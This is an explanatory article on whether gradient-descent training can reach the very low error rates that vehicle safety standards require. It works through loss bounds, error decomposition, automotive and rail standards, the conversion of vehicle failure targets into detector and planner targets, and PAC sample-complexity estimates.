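# Can gradient-based training reach the very small error rates that safety-critical driving models need?

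## What does it mean to train a model to a given error?

An automated vehicle steers and brakes using software that turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a description of the road, including the positions of lane edges and cyclists. Engineers train the part of the software that recognises these things rather than writing it by hand. They collect examples with known answers and run an algorithm that adjusts millions of numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly match those answers. The algorithm is nearly always a form of gradient descent, which changes the numbers a little at a time in the direction that most quickly lowers an average penalty over the examples.

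Training lowers an average penalty, but safety requirements for vehicles cap the rate of very rare failures, in some cases at one in ten million hours or fewer. It is unclear whether lowering the average can ever bring a vehicle under such a cap, however long training continues, or whether anyone could tell if it did. A pedestrian detector is enough to introduce the few machine learning concepts needed to see where the difficulty might lie.

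### A detector and its errors

A detector that labels each camera image "pedestrian" or "clear" is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its neural network uses adjustable numbers $w$, called parameters, to compute a score $f_w(x)$ from the image $x$. A positive score means "pedestrian" and a negative score means "clear". The correct answer $y$ is $+1$ for "pedestrian" and $-1$ for "clear", so the product $z = y f_w(x)$ is positive when the detector is right and negative when it is wrong. The size of $z$ is the score's distance from zero, where the detector's answer changes.

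The training error is the share of training images that the detector gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a new image from the conditions of use wrong. The two can differ by any amount. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a classifier that stores every training example with its answer and responds arbitrarily to everything else. Its training error is zero, but it has no guaranteed accuracy on new examples.

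A network's true error depends on "the conditions of use". *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the total probability, in operation, of the images that the network gets wrong. The paper points out that this is also the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, if each camera image counts as one demand. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) cautions that even an accurate estimate of the true error may not match the errors that occur over a finite stretch of driving. It also warns that a training set that is representative overall may still contain very few dangerous cases, because those are rare.

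An error target, written $\epsilon$, is the largest share of errors or rate of failures that a requirement allows, and its unit matters. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. A true error of one in ten million per image then produces an error about every 278 hours, far more often than once in ten million hours. Most of those errors would do no harm, since the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but errors on successive images of the same badly lit pedestrian tend to occur together. The detector's true error is therefore different from the failure rate of the whole vehicle, which is its expected number of harmful failures per hour. The failure rate demonstrated by testing is a third quantity. Gradient descent does not act directly on any of these, or even on the training error.

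### Why training lowers a loss

The training error has no useful slope. If the detector gets 300 of 100,000 training images wrong, it will almost certainly still get 300 wrong after one parameter changes by a millionth. The count is flat nearly everywhere and jumps where some image's score crosses zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the parameters. Bottou and colleagues call direct minimisation of the count impractical at large scale because the jumps turn it into a combinatorial search. *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) also objects that the count ignores the size of a mistake. A missed pedestrian adds one to the count whether the image's score is just below zero or strongly negative.

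Engineers therefore put a smooth quantity, the loss, in place of the count. A common choice for two classes is the logistic loss,

$$\ell(z) = \ln(1 + e^{-z}).$$

It is about 0.007 for an image with $z = 5$, which the detector gets comfortably right, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ at the boundary $z = 0$, and about 5.007 at $z = -5$. Average it over all $n$ training images and call the result $L(w)$. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists the slope of $L$ with respect to every parameter, and one step of gradient descent is

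$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $\eta$, the step size, sets how far to move. With a million training images, a single such step means running the network on all million before changing anything. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one image at random, or in practice a small batch, and steps according to the loss on that alone. Each step points only roughly the right way but costs a tiny fraction as much.

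The logistic loss weights each image's effect on the parameters by a factor $1/(1+e^{z})$, as Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2020) set out in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?* The factor is 0.99 for an image at $z = -5$, 0.5 at the boundary, and 0.00005 at $z = 10$. Images that the detector already gets right therefore contribute very little to training, but never exactly nothing. The loss also never reaches zero because, as Chatterji and colleagues note, driving it there requires the parameters to grow without limit. In practice, one trains only until the loss is below some positive level.

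What does a given level of loss buy in terms of errors? Every image that the detector gets wrong has $z \le 0$ and hence a loss of at least $\ln 2$, while every other image has a loss above zero. If $k$ of the $n$ images are wrong, the average loss is at least $(k/n)\ln 2$. Turn this round:

$$L(w) < \epsilon \ln 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{training error} < \epsilon.$$

The constant in the bound cannot be improved. A linear model that starts with all parameters at zero gives every image a score of zero, so its loss is $\ln 2$, the starting value in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025). If a score of zero counts as a mistake, that model gets every image wrong and meets the bound with equality. Some papers, such as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), use a base-2 logarithm in the loss, which divides it by $\ln 2$ and makes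 the average loss itself an upper bound on the training error.

For $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, the loss has to fall below about $7 \times 10^{-8}$. With a million training images, a loss this low rules out any training error, because a single mistake would add at least $7 \times 10^{-7}$ to the average. In general, a model trained on fewer than $1/\epsilon$ images can meet the target only if it makes no errors on them.

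The converse does not hold, because a detector can make fewer errors and still have a higher average loss. Suppose one detector gets 10 of 1,000 images wrong, all narrowly ($z = -0.1$), and another gets 2 wrong, both badly ($z = -20$), while both have $z = 5$ on every other image. The average loss is 0.014 for the detector with 10 errors and 0.047 for the one with 2. Minimizing average loss would therefore select the detector that makes five times as many errors.

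The loss may also rise temporarily during training, so a rising loss curve doesn't prove that training has failed. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, prove that on linearly separable data, steps so large that the loss at first oscillates can reach a lower loss than a steady descent in the same number of steps. For SGD, they bound the expected loss and the true error separately, and only the bound on the error allows an arbitrarily large step size. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, sharpen the analysis of the oscillating phase.

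### Four parts of the true error

Suppose training has ended and the detector's true error is still too high. What should the engineers change? Learning theory had long divided the avoidable error in two, one part due to the limits of the model and the other due to the limits of the data, on the assumption that training finds the best fit to the data. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, dropped that assumption and added a term for training that stops short. With the unavoidable part written in front, the split reads

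$$E(\tilde f) = E(f^*) + [E(f_{\mathcal F}) - E(f^*)] + [E(f_n) - E(f_{\mathcal F})] + [E(\tilde f) - E(f_n)].$$

Here $E$ is the true error, and the same identity holds for the expected loss. The equation is true by construction because its terms cancel in pairs, so the interesting part is the four detectors it compares.

The best possible detector is $f^*$, and its error $E(f^*)$ is irreducible. This error is above zero whenever the image is ambiguous, for instance when one person labels a dark shape at the kerb a pedestrian and another labels it a bin. (A thermal camera might resolve the ambiguity, but that changes the task.) The best detector that the chosen network could express with any parameters is $f_{\mathcal F}$, and its additional error over $f^*$ is the approximation error. A network too small to represent a child half hidden behind a parked car will miss that child however long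 training lasts. The detector in the same family that best fits the available training images is $f_n$. It differs from $f_{\mathcal F}$ because the images are a finite sample, which may include hardly any wheelchair users, and the resulting increase in error is the estimation error. The detector the engineers have when they stop training is $\tilde f$, and the difference between its error and that of $f_n$ is the optimisation error.

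Suppose the four detectors, in the order just given, make 20, 50, 400 and 550 errors per million images. The four parts of the error are then 20, 30, 350 and 150. Training the last detector longer can remove at most 150 of its 550 errors. No amount of data, model size or training can reach a target of 10 per million, because the irreducible part alone is 20.

Bottou and Bousquet tabulate how each avoidable part usually moves. With a row for the irreducible part, and with their "tolerance" turned round into training time, the picture is this:

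| Part of the true error | More training data | Larger model | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Approximation | unchanged | falls | unchanged |
| Estimation | falls | rises | unchanged |
| Optimisation | no fixed direction | no fixed direction | falls |

Two entries need a qualification. The classical view is that a larger model raises the estimation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer bounds that depend on the magnitude of the parameters instead of their number, and these can stay meaningful even when parameters outnumber examples. Longer training reliably improves only the fit to the training set. Bottou and colleagues describe how stopping early often gives a lower true error than training to the end, in which case the "optimisation error" is negative.

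Which part of the error dominates depends on whether examples or computing runs out first. When examples are scarce and computing is plentiful, one can train until the optimisation error is negligible, and the remaining error comes from the other parts in the table. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing is scarce, fitting the data less exactly and processing more of it can lower the true error. In their analysis, which covers linear models with a convex loss, SGD is a poor way to minimise the training loss precisely but one of the quickest ways to reach a low true error. A developer of driving software probably faces both shortages, because data on ordinary traffic arrives faster than anyone can process it, while images of a person lying in the road at night remain few.

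For classification, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, come close to proving that all the parts of the error can be small together. Their result covers a two-layer network and assumes that the classes are cleanly separable in a certain technical sense. If the target training loss is $\epsilon$, then with high probability the true error is at most $2\epsilon$ plus two sampling terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With a million examples and a probability of 96 per cent, the smaller sampling term is about 0.01, so even with a training loss of $10^{-7}$ the bound on the error is no better than about 1 per cent. This limit comes from the proof, and the detector's true error may be lower. Ji and Telgarsky mention another argument that needs fewer examples but has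 large constants.

For neural networks in general, the optimisation error is hard to bound because the loss is not convex in the parameters. It can have many local minima, and Jiao and colleagues stress that reaching a point where the gradient vanishes does not limit how far the loss is above its global minimum. Many analyses in their review set the optimisation error to zero. The complete guarantees they present cover two problems, estimating an unknown function from noisy samples and solving a class of differential equations. Both guarantees are for a special architecture that adds together the outputs of independent sub-networks, and they do not extend to a pedestrian detector.

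### Three questions in one

Whether gradient-based training can reach a very small error is really three questions. Does a good enough model exist, given the irreducible error and the limits of the architecture? Can gradient descent find it in feasible time from feasible data? And can anyone verify that it has? A yes to one does not carry over to the next, as two cases show:

- A perfect detector exists, but gradient descent needs on the order of $10^{12}$ steps to find it.
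- Gradient descent has found a detector with a true error of $10^{-9}$, but the only test available has a million images.

The $10^{12}$ comes from a theorem in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper constructs datasets that a linear classifier can separate without error, with a margin $\gamma$. The margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example, on a scale where no example lies further than 1 from the origin. Any method that relies only on gradients needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ steps to find a separating classifier on these data, which is $10^{12}$ steps when $\gamma = 10^{-6}$. The example is artificial, and its margin may be much narrower than that of real road images, but it shows that the existence of an error-free classifier does not guarantee that gradient-based training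 can find one in a practical number of steps.

In the test with a million images, the detector with a true error of $10^{-9}$ will make no mistakes 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector with an error of $10^{-7}$ will also make none about 90 per cent of the time, and one with an error of $10^{-6}$ will make none 37 per cent of the time, so a clean result hardly separates them. The test images must also have played no part in training. Bottou and colleagues explain that the standard bound on the gap between measured and true error holds for a classifier chosen in advance, whereas training would choose the classifier to fit the same images used to measure its error.

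Conversely, verifying that a particular trained detector meets the target would show that such a detector exists and that training found it, without a convergence theorem. The obstacle is the amount of data this verification requires. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that guaranteeing a fatality rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take about $10^9$ hours of driving, or some thirty billion miles, and therefore argues for building safety on an explicit model of safe driving rather than on data alone.

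## How small an error do safety standards ask for?

Researchers proposed the goal of $10^{-9}$ fatalities per hour behind that estimate, and it is not a legal limit. Standards and laws contain figures of similar size. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) collects several of them. Another is associated with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The figures limit different things, and none of them limits the true error of a trained model.

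| Rule | What it limits | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 3 | failures of one safety-related part | $10^{-7}$ per hour, or $10^{-3}$ per use |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | failures of one safety-related part | $10^{-8}$ per hour, or $10^{-4}$ per use |
| ISO 26262, strictest level | dangerous random hardware faults | $10^{-8}$ per hour |
| Aviation | failures of one key aircraft component | $10^{-9}$ per flight hour |
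| EU regulation 2022/1426 | deaths | $10^{-7}$ per hour, indicative only |

IEC 61508 grades parts by safety integrity level, from 1 for low risk to 4 for high risk, and each step up divides the permitted failure rate by ten. The hourly figures are for parts in continuous operation, and the figures per use are for parts that act only occasionally. A level 4 part that acts once in 10,000 hours and fails once in 10,000 uses has an hourly failure rate of $10^{-8}$, so the two columns agree for that part. But if each of a pedestrian detector's ten images a second counted as a use, level 4 would allow 3.6 wrong images an hour, far more than the hourly column allows.

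Goldman and Tsotsos give a target of $10^{-7}$ failures per flight hour for a whole aircraft. A hundred key components, each failing at $10^{-9}$ per hour, would together reach that rate, which is one reason a component's target has to be stricter than the vehicle's.

Engineers usually quote the EU figure in the table from the 2022 text of the regulation, which offers it to manufacturers as an indication. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Most of the regulation covers other matters, which a UK government memorandum lists as performance requirements for different traffic scenarios, criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept, and rules for testing. EU law has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022 under a small-series scheme, which the European Commission says is limited to 1,500 registrations a year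 for each vehicle type. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 3,000 hours a year, a rate of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour means an expected 0.45 deaths a year.

### Hardware faults and a model's mistakes

The $10^{-8}$ per hour that Goldman and Tsotsos give for road vehicles matches a target in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. ISO 26262 sorts hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and sets this target for ASIL D. The target covers only random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory bit flipped by radiation. Engineers know from tests and field returns roughly how often each kind of part fails, so they can add up the rates and compare the sum with the target.

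A trained model makes mistakes even when its hardware works correctly. If a detector labels an image of a child in a dark coat "clear", it will do so every time it receives that image. The computer could meet the ISO 26262 hardware target while the detector missed one pedestrian in a hundred. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) combines hardware faults and model errors in a single perception error rate, because a flipped bit and a poorly trained model can each make the vehicle miss an object. The ISO 26262 target limits only the hardware's share of that rate.

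ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software. The ASIL determines how rigorous the development has to be. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, the standard specifies 75 software techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. For example, it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. The paper also expresses doubt that developers could ever reach an acceptable error rate at the high levels just by enlarging or improving the training set. This 2017 judgement rests on the "curse of dimensionality", the very rapid growth in the number of possible inputs as the number of variables per input increases, not on measured error rates.

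The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It finds that current trained components fall short of safety-critical standards because ordinary training gives up accuracy in rare conditions to gain it in common ones.

### What the newer rules require

A different standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from a vehicle that works as built but not well enough. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A detector with a tiny error rate on known scenarios therefore meets only part of the requirement.

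ISO 21448 leaves the permitted level of residual risk to an acceptance criterion, which a developer or regulator agrees to before release. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that this criterion can be qualitative or quantitative. A quantitative one might be $P(\text{harm}) \le 10^{-x}$ per hour, and the developer has to justify the choice of $x$. The standard mentions several possible grounds: that the new system is at least as good as existing ones, that it is safer on balance than human drivers, that it is as safe as is reasonably practicable, or that it adds little risk of death compared with natural causes.

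A safety target based on comparison with human drivers depends on what one counts and where. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) supposes, in an example for a system that drives in traffic jams, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in $10^9$ hours of manual driving, or $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Oboril and colleagues use German motorway statistics for 2019, with 19,980 accidents that caused severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident in $1.3 \times 10^5$ hours, or about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. The motorway rate is about fifty times the traffic-jam rate, though the traffic-jam counts are only illustrative. "Ten times safer than a human driver" would therefore mean $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour on the traffic-jam baseline and $8 \times 10^{-7}$ on the motorway baseline.

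ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two automotive standards to functions that rely on AI. Developers derive the model's safety requirements from the vehicle's, then use evidence about data, training and testing to argue that the model meets them. This document doesn't set a universal error rate either.

The same approach now has international backing. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new text as UN Regulation No. 185. A companion Global Technical Regulation went before the same June session. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion text requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, to validate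 the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor vehicles after release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.)

Neither text relies mainly on a numerical limit. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also finds no single performance metric with a clear cutoff in the draft. The overall requirement is that the vehicle pose no unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) criticises two earlier texts, UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation of 2022, for defining when risk is "unreasonable" without defining risk itself.

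Countries are developing their own rules at different speeds. At a UN working party in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, while the United States planned to publish the draft for public comment. UN guidance on what evidence would count was still due to be refined before a September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A developer in late 2026 therefore has to choose a numerical target, defend it, and work out what it implies for each trained model in the vehicle.

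### From a vehicle target to a detector target

Suppose the developer settles on $10^{-7}$ harmful failures per hour and, to keep things simple, gives the whole allowance to the pedestrian detector. At 36,000 images an hour, and if every wrong image did harm, the detector's true error could be at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{36{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-12} \text{ per image.}$$

Suppose instead that harm occurs only when the detector misses a pedestrian all the way through a critical situation, such as someone stepping out in front of the car, and that these situations arise once in 100 hours. The failure rate is then the number of critical situations per hour times the probability of a miss in each:

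$$10^{-7} = 10^{-2} \times 10^{-5}.$$

The detector is now allowed to miss one critical situation in 100,000. The permitted error differs by a factor of more than three million between the two calculations, even though both use the same vehicle target.

The error rate per image that a detector needs for a miss rate of $10^{-5}$ per situation depends on how its errors are correlated across images. If the situation lasts three seconds, the detector has 30 chances to see the pedestrian. If its errors on successive images were independent, it could miss the pedestrian in 68% of images and still meet the target, since $0.68^{30} \approx 10^{-5}$. If a pedestrian missed in the first image stays missed, the probability of a miss in that image has to be $10^{-5}$. Real detectors fall somewhere between these two cases, and we can't tell where from the error rate per image alone.

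An error rate averaged over all driving is even less informative. The detector processes 3.6 million images in 100 hours, and the 30 critical ones make up about 8 in a million. A detector with a true error of 10 in a million could get all 30 wrong. The vehicle would then fail once in 100 hours, which is 100,000 times the permitted rate.

Many kinds of situation have to share the allowance, and not every collision injures anyone. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the general calculation: multiply the probability of a crash in each scenario by the severity of its consequences and by how often the scenario arises, then add up the results. Suppose half of the $10^{-7}$ goes to pedestrians who step out, which happens once in 100 hours, and half to people lying in the road, whom the vehicle meets once in 100,000 hours. The permitted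 miss rates are then $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the pedestrians who step out and $5 \times 10^{-3}$ for the people lying down. The target for the rarer situation is a thousand times looser, but there are also only a thousandth as many examples of it.

The developer doesn't have to split the allowance equally. The National Academies recommend much lower error rates in scenarios where the harm would be more severe. They also describe a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design, for instance with redundant sensors.

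### From missed vehicles to collisions

Oboril and colleagues, at Intel and Mobileye, carried out this kind of conversion with recorded traffic. They wanted a mean time between failures (MTBF) of $10^6$ or $10^7$ hours, where a failure is a collision. In its simplest form, their model is

$$\lambda = \lambda_p \times p_S, \qquad \text{MTBF} = 1/\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the vehicle's collision rate, $\lambda_p$ is the rate of perception errors, and $p_S$ is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision. The full model sums this product over error types, speed ranges and road types.

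They estimated $p_S$ from highD, a dataset of 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, and included only cars following another car in lane at 80 to 180 km/h. A situation counted as dangerous if the car in front was braking, or was slow enough that the following car would reach it within five seconds. Situations were dangerous 31 per cent of the time at 80–100 km/h, 18 per cent at 100–130 km/h, and 12 per cent above 130 km/h. Weighting each speed range by its share of the driving gives $p_S \approx 0.2$, so about one severe miss in five would end in a collision.

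An MTBF of $10^6$ hours then requires at most $5 \times 10^{-6}$ severe misses per hour, which the paper rounds to a perception error rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour. At ten images a second, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour is about $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ per image. The requirement is this strict because the model treats a fifth of all motorway driving as dangerous and every frame as an entirely new situation, so a single missed frame can be enough to cause a collision.

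Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, starting from the misses of a real detector. PointPillars, a published lidar-based detector, made three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. The misses lasted 17 frames in total, or about 12 missed frames per hour, which in their model leads to a collision every 0.4 hours. That miss rate is more than two million times what an MTBF of $10^6$ hours allows. If the three misses are counted instead of the 17 frames, the rate is still about 400,000 times too high. Neither ratio is a forecast for a commercial vehicle. Oboril and colleagues point out that PointPillars is an academic detector that finds around 90 per cent of objects, that a real vehicle would combine several sensors, and that they assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle in front is standing still.

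The requirement leaves out false alarms, and it leaves out planning errors on the assumption that a formal safety rule catches them. It also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could break this assumption by blinding a sensor just as the traffic ahead brakes. But even if every severe miss fell in a dangerous moment, $p_S$ would rise only from 0.2 to 1, which would tighten the requirement fivefold, to $10^{-6}$ per hour. The data may be a bigger weakness. The distribution of speeds in highD still changed considerably with each additional recording, so 150 hours was too little to represent German motorway driving.

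### Obstacle detection on trains

When it is unclear what lies ahead, a train can usually brake, which makes a strict target easier to reach. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) studies unstaffed freight trains on open lines, where people and objects can get onto the track. The obstacle detector has to meet safety integrity level 3, with a hazard rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour. The paper concludes that cameras alone can already achieve this at up to 120 km/h.

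The rate applies to a combination of three units, each with two channels. A voter accepts a result only if all three units agree, and otherwise the train falls back to a safe state. The target for any single neural network can therefore be looser than $10^{-7}$ per hour, provided the channels fail independently. The analysis treats some inputs as parameters, so engineers can see how each affects the hazard rate and fill in measured values later. One parameter is the probability that the trained network misclassifies an obstacle, for which the team proposes a separate statistical test.

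The speed limit exists because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. The team considers certifying driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

The argument applies only partly to cars, because braking whenever the sensors disagree is itself dangerous on a motorway. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h can cause a severe rear-end collision if the car behind is following at less than 20 metres.

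### When the model makes decisions

A driving decision can have several acceptable answers, unlike the question of whether a pedestrian is present. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) evaluated Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation. They measured its error as the average distance between the planned path and the recorded path. On undisturbed images, the error was 1.31 metres for lane keeping and 3.11 metres for right turns.

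These distances cannot be used to calculate failures per hour, because a path 1.3 metres from the recorded one may be a safe way round a parked van or may lead into oncoming traffic. The average error can also be a misleading measure of danger. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise to the images, it took more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping to raise the model's average error by 15 per cent. Yet among cases where a disturbance changed the model's explanation, 11.8 per cent of those at stop signals were in the two bands with the largest deviations, compared with 2.9 per cent for lane keeping. Large deviations are only a stand-in for harm, because the study had no collision data. Priyadershi and Frtunikj add that automotive safety standards do not yet cover planners of this kind.

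One way to make decision errors countable is to lay down a rule, for example that a decision is wrong if it takes the vehicle closer to another than a stated safe distance. The conversion then works much as it does for the detector. Suppose that a vehicle makes 20 decisions an hour in which a wrong choice could injure someone, such as merging or turning across traffic. Suppose also that only one wrong choice in 100 does so, because another driver brakes or the planner corrects itself in time. A vehicle target of $10^{-7}$ per hour then allows an error rate of

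$$\frac{10^{-7}}{20 \times 0.01} = 5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per decision.}$$

Both the 20 and the 0.01 depend on the planner. A planner that follows closely and merges into small gaps gets into more critical situations than a cautious one, and leaves others less time to react. Oboril and colleagues warn that even for a perception model, recordings of human drivers can misstate how often dangerous situations occur, because an automated vehicle drives differently. The developer of a planner would have to measure both numbers with that planner in control. Retraining it could change the permitted error rate even if the target for the vehicle stayed the same.

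## How many examples does a small error require?

A detector may be allowed to miss only one critical situation in 100,000, and a planner to get only one decision in two million wrong. In statistical learning theory, the number of examples that guarantees a given true error with a given confidence is called the sample complexity. Even for a simple model, it is about a hundred thousand examples for an error of 1 per cent, and a hundred billion for an error of one in a hundred million. These figures assume worst-case data, so real driving data may require far fewer examples. They also apply to the average error over all images, and a guarantee for every individual image can require vastly more.

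### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard definition goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. A learner receives $n$ independent examples with correct answers and returns a classifier $\hat f$. In the realizable case, the correct answers come from an unknown member of a known class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture, so some model in the class makes no errors. The learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if

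$$P\big[E(\hat f) \le \epsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

whichever member of the class supplies the answers and whatever distribution the examples come from. $E$ is the true error, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of an unlucky training set that leaves the classifier above the error target $\epsilon$.

The number of examples required also depends on how flexible the class is. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than $t$ metres" have $d = 1$, because they can give either answer for one distance, but no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. A linear classifier that weighs 999 measurements of an image and adds a constant has $d = 1{,}000$.

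Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that in the realizable case the best possible learner needs on the order of

$$n \approx \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples, which closed a gap that had stood for decades. His learner takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. If a learner instead returns any classifier that makes no training errors, the classical guarantee multiplies $d$ by a further $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, or about 18 at $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

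If no model in the class is free of errors, the rate gets worse and $\epsilon$ changes its meaning. It now stands for the true error in excess of the best model in the class. Zhang (2019), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, shows that any learner then needs at least on the order of

$$n \approx \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples in the worst case, and that minimising the training error achieves this up to a logarithm. If the best detector in the class makes 20 errors per million images, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ only promises a detector that makes 20.01.

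### Where the two rates come from

Suppose a detector is wrong about people carrying large umbrellas, who appear in a share $\epsilon$ of all images, and suppose nothing in the other images would help to correct it. Training can fix the fault only if the training set includes such a person. The probability that $n$ independent images include none is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n},$$

which drops below $\delta$ once $n \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 460,000 images just to be 99 per cent sure of one umbrella.

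The same reasoning covers a whole class. If the class has $N$ classifiers, each one with a true error above $\epsilon$ has at most an $e^{-\epsilon n}$ chance of getting all $n$ examples right. The chance that any of them does so is at most $N e^{-\epsilon n}$, and this is below $\delta$ when $n \ge (\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon$. For infinite classes, a longer argument puts $d$ in the place of $\ln N$. (A test of one finished detector involves no choice among classifiers, so this term drops out.)

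No learner can avoid needing a number of examples that depends on $d$. Suppose $d-1$ rare kinds of image are equally likely and have a total probability of $8\epsilon$, and the class can label them in any combination. Seeing one kind then gives no information about the labels of the others. Among $(d-1)/(32\epsilon)$ examples, about $(d-1)/4$ will be rare ones, so on average at least three quarters of the rare kinds are missing from the training set. The learner has to guess their labels and gets half of them wrong, for a true error of at least $3\epsilon$. This construction matches a lower bound of $(d-1)/(32\epsilon)$ that Hanneke quotes from 1989 work.

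Ambiguous labels make the number of images needed grow with the inverse square of the difference being measured. Suppose two detectors disagree only about dark shapes at the kerb, which appear in 2 per cent of images. With clean labels, one such shape is enough to show which detector is better, and about 50 images will usually contain one. But if labellers split almost evenly over these shapes, the measured difference between the detectors over $n$ images fluctuates by about $\sqrt{0.02/n}$. Detecting a true difference of $10^{-5}$ then takes about $0.02/(10^{-5})^2$, or 200 million, images.

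The square matters less than it seems for a safety target, though. If labels are evenly split on 2 per cent of images, any detector has an error of at least about 1 per cent, so it fails the target whatever the sample size. If the best detector meets a target of $\epsilon$, such images can make up at most about $2\epsilon$ of the data, and the same calculation shows that roughly $2/\epsilon$ images are needed.

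### The numbers for three targets

The table uses $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The first and last columns of counts omit constant factors. The middle column gives a proven minimum, meaning that for some distribution no learner can manage with fewer examples.

| Error target | Realizable case | Proven minimum, realizable case | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^5$ | 3,100 | $10^7$ |
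| $10^{-5}$ | $10^8$ | $3.1 \times 10^6$ | $10^{13}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{11}$ | $3.1 \times 10^9$ | $10^{19}$ |

The constants can be large. Course notes from the University of British Columbia give a number of examples that is always enough in the last column's case. At $\epsilon = 10^{-2}$, that number is about 6 billion, roughly 600 times the entry in the table.

A thousand vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year and record ten images a second would collect $10^{11}$ images in about eleven months and $10^{19}$ in 93 million years. Even eleven months is optimistic, because the theory assumes independent examples with correct answers, and successive images of a road are nearly identical. If only one image a minute counts as new, collecting $10^{11}$ would take more than 500 years.

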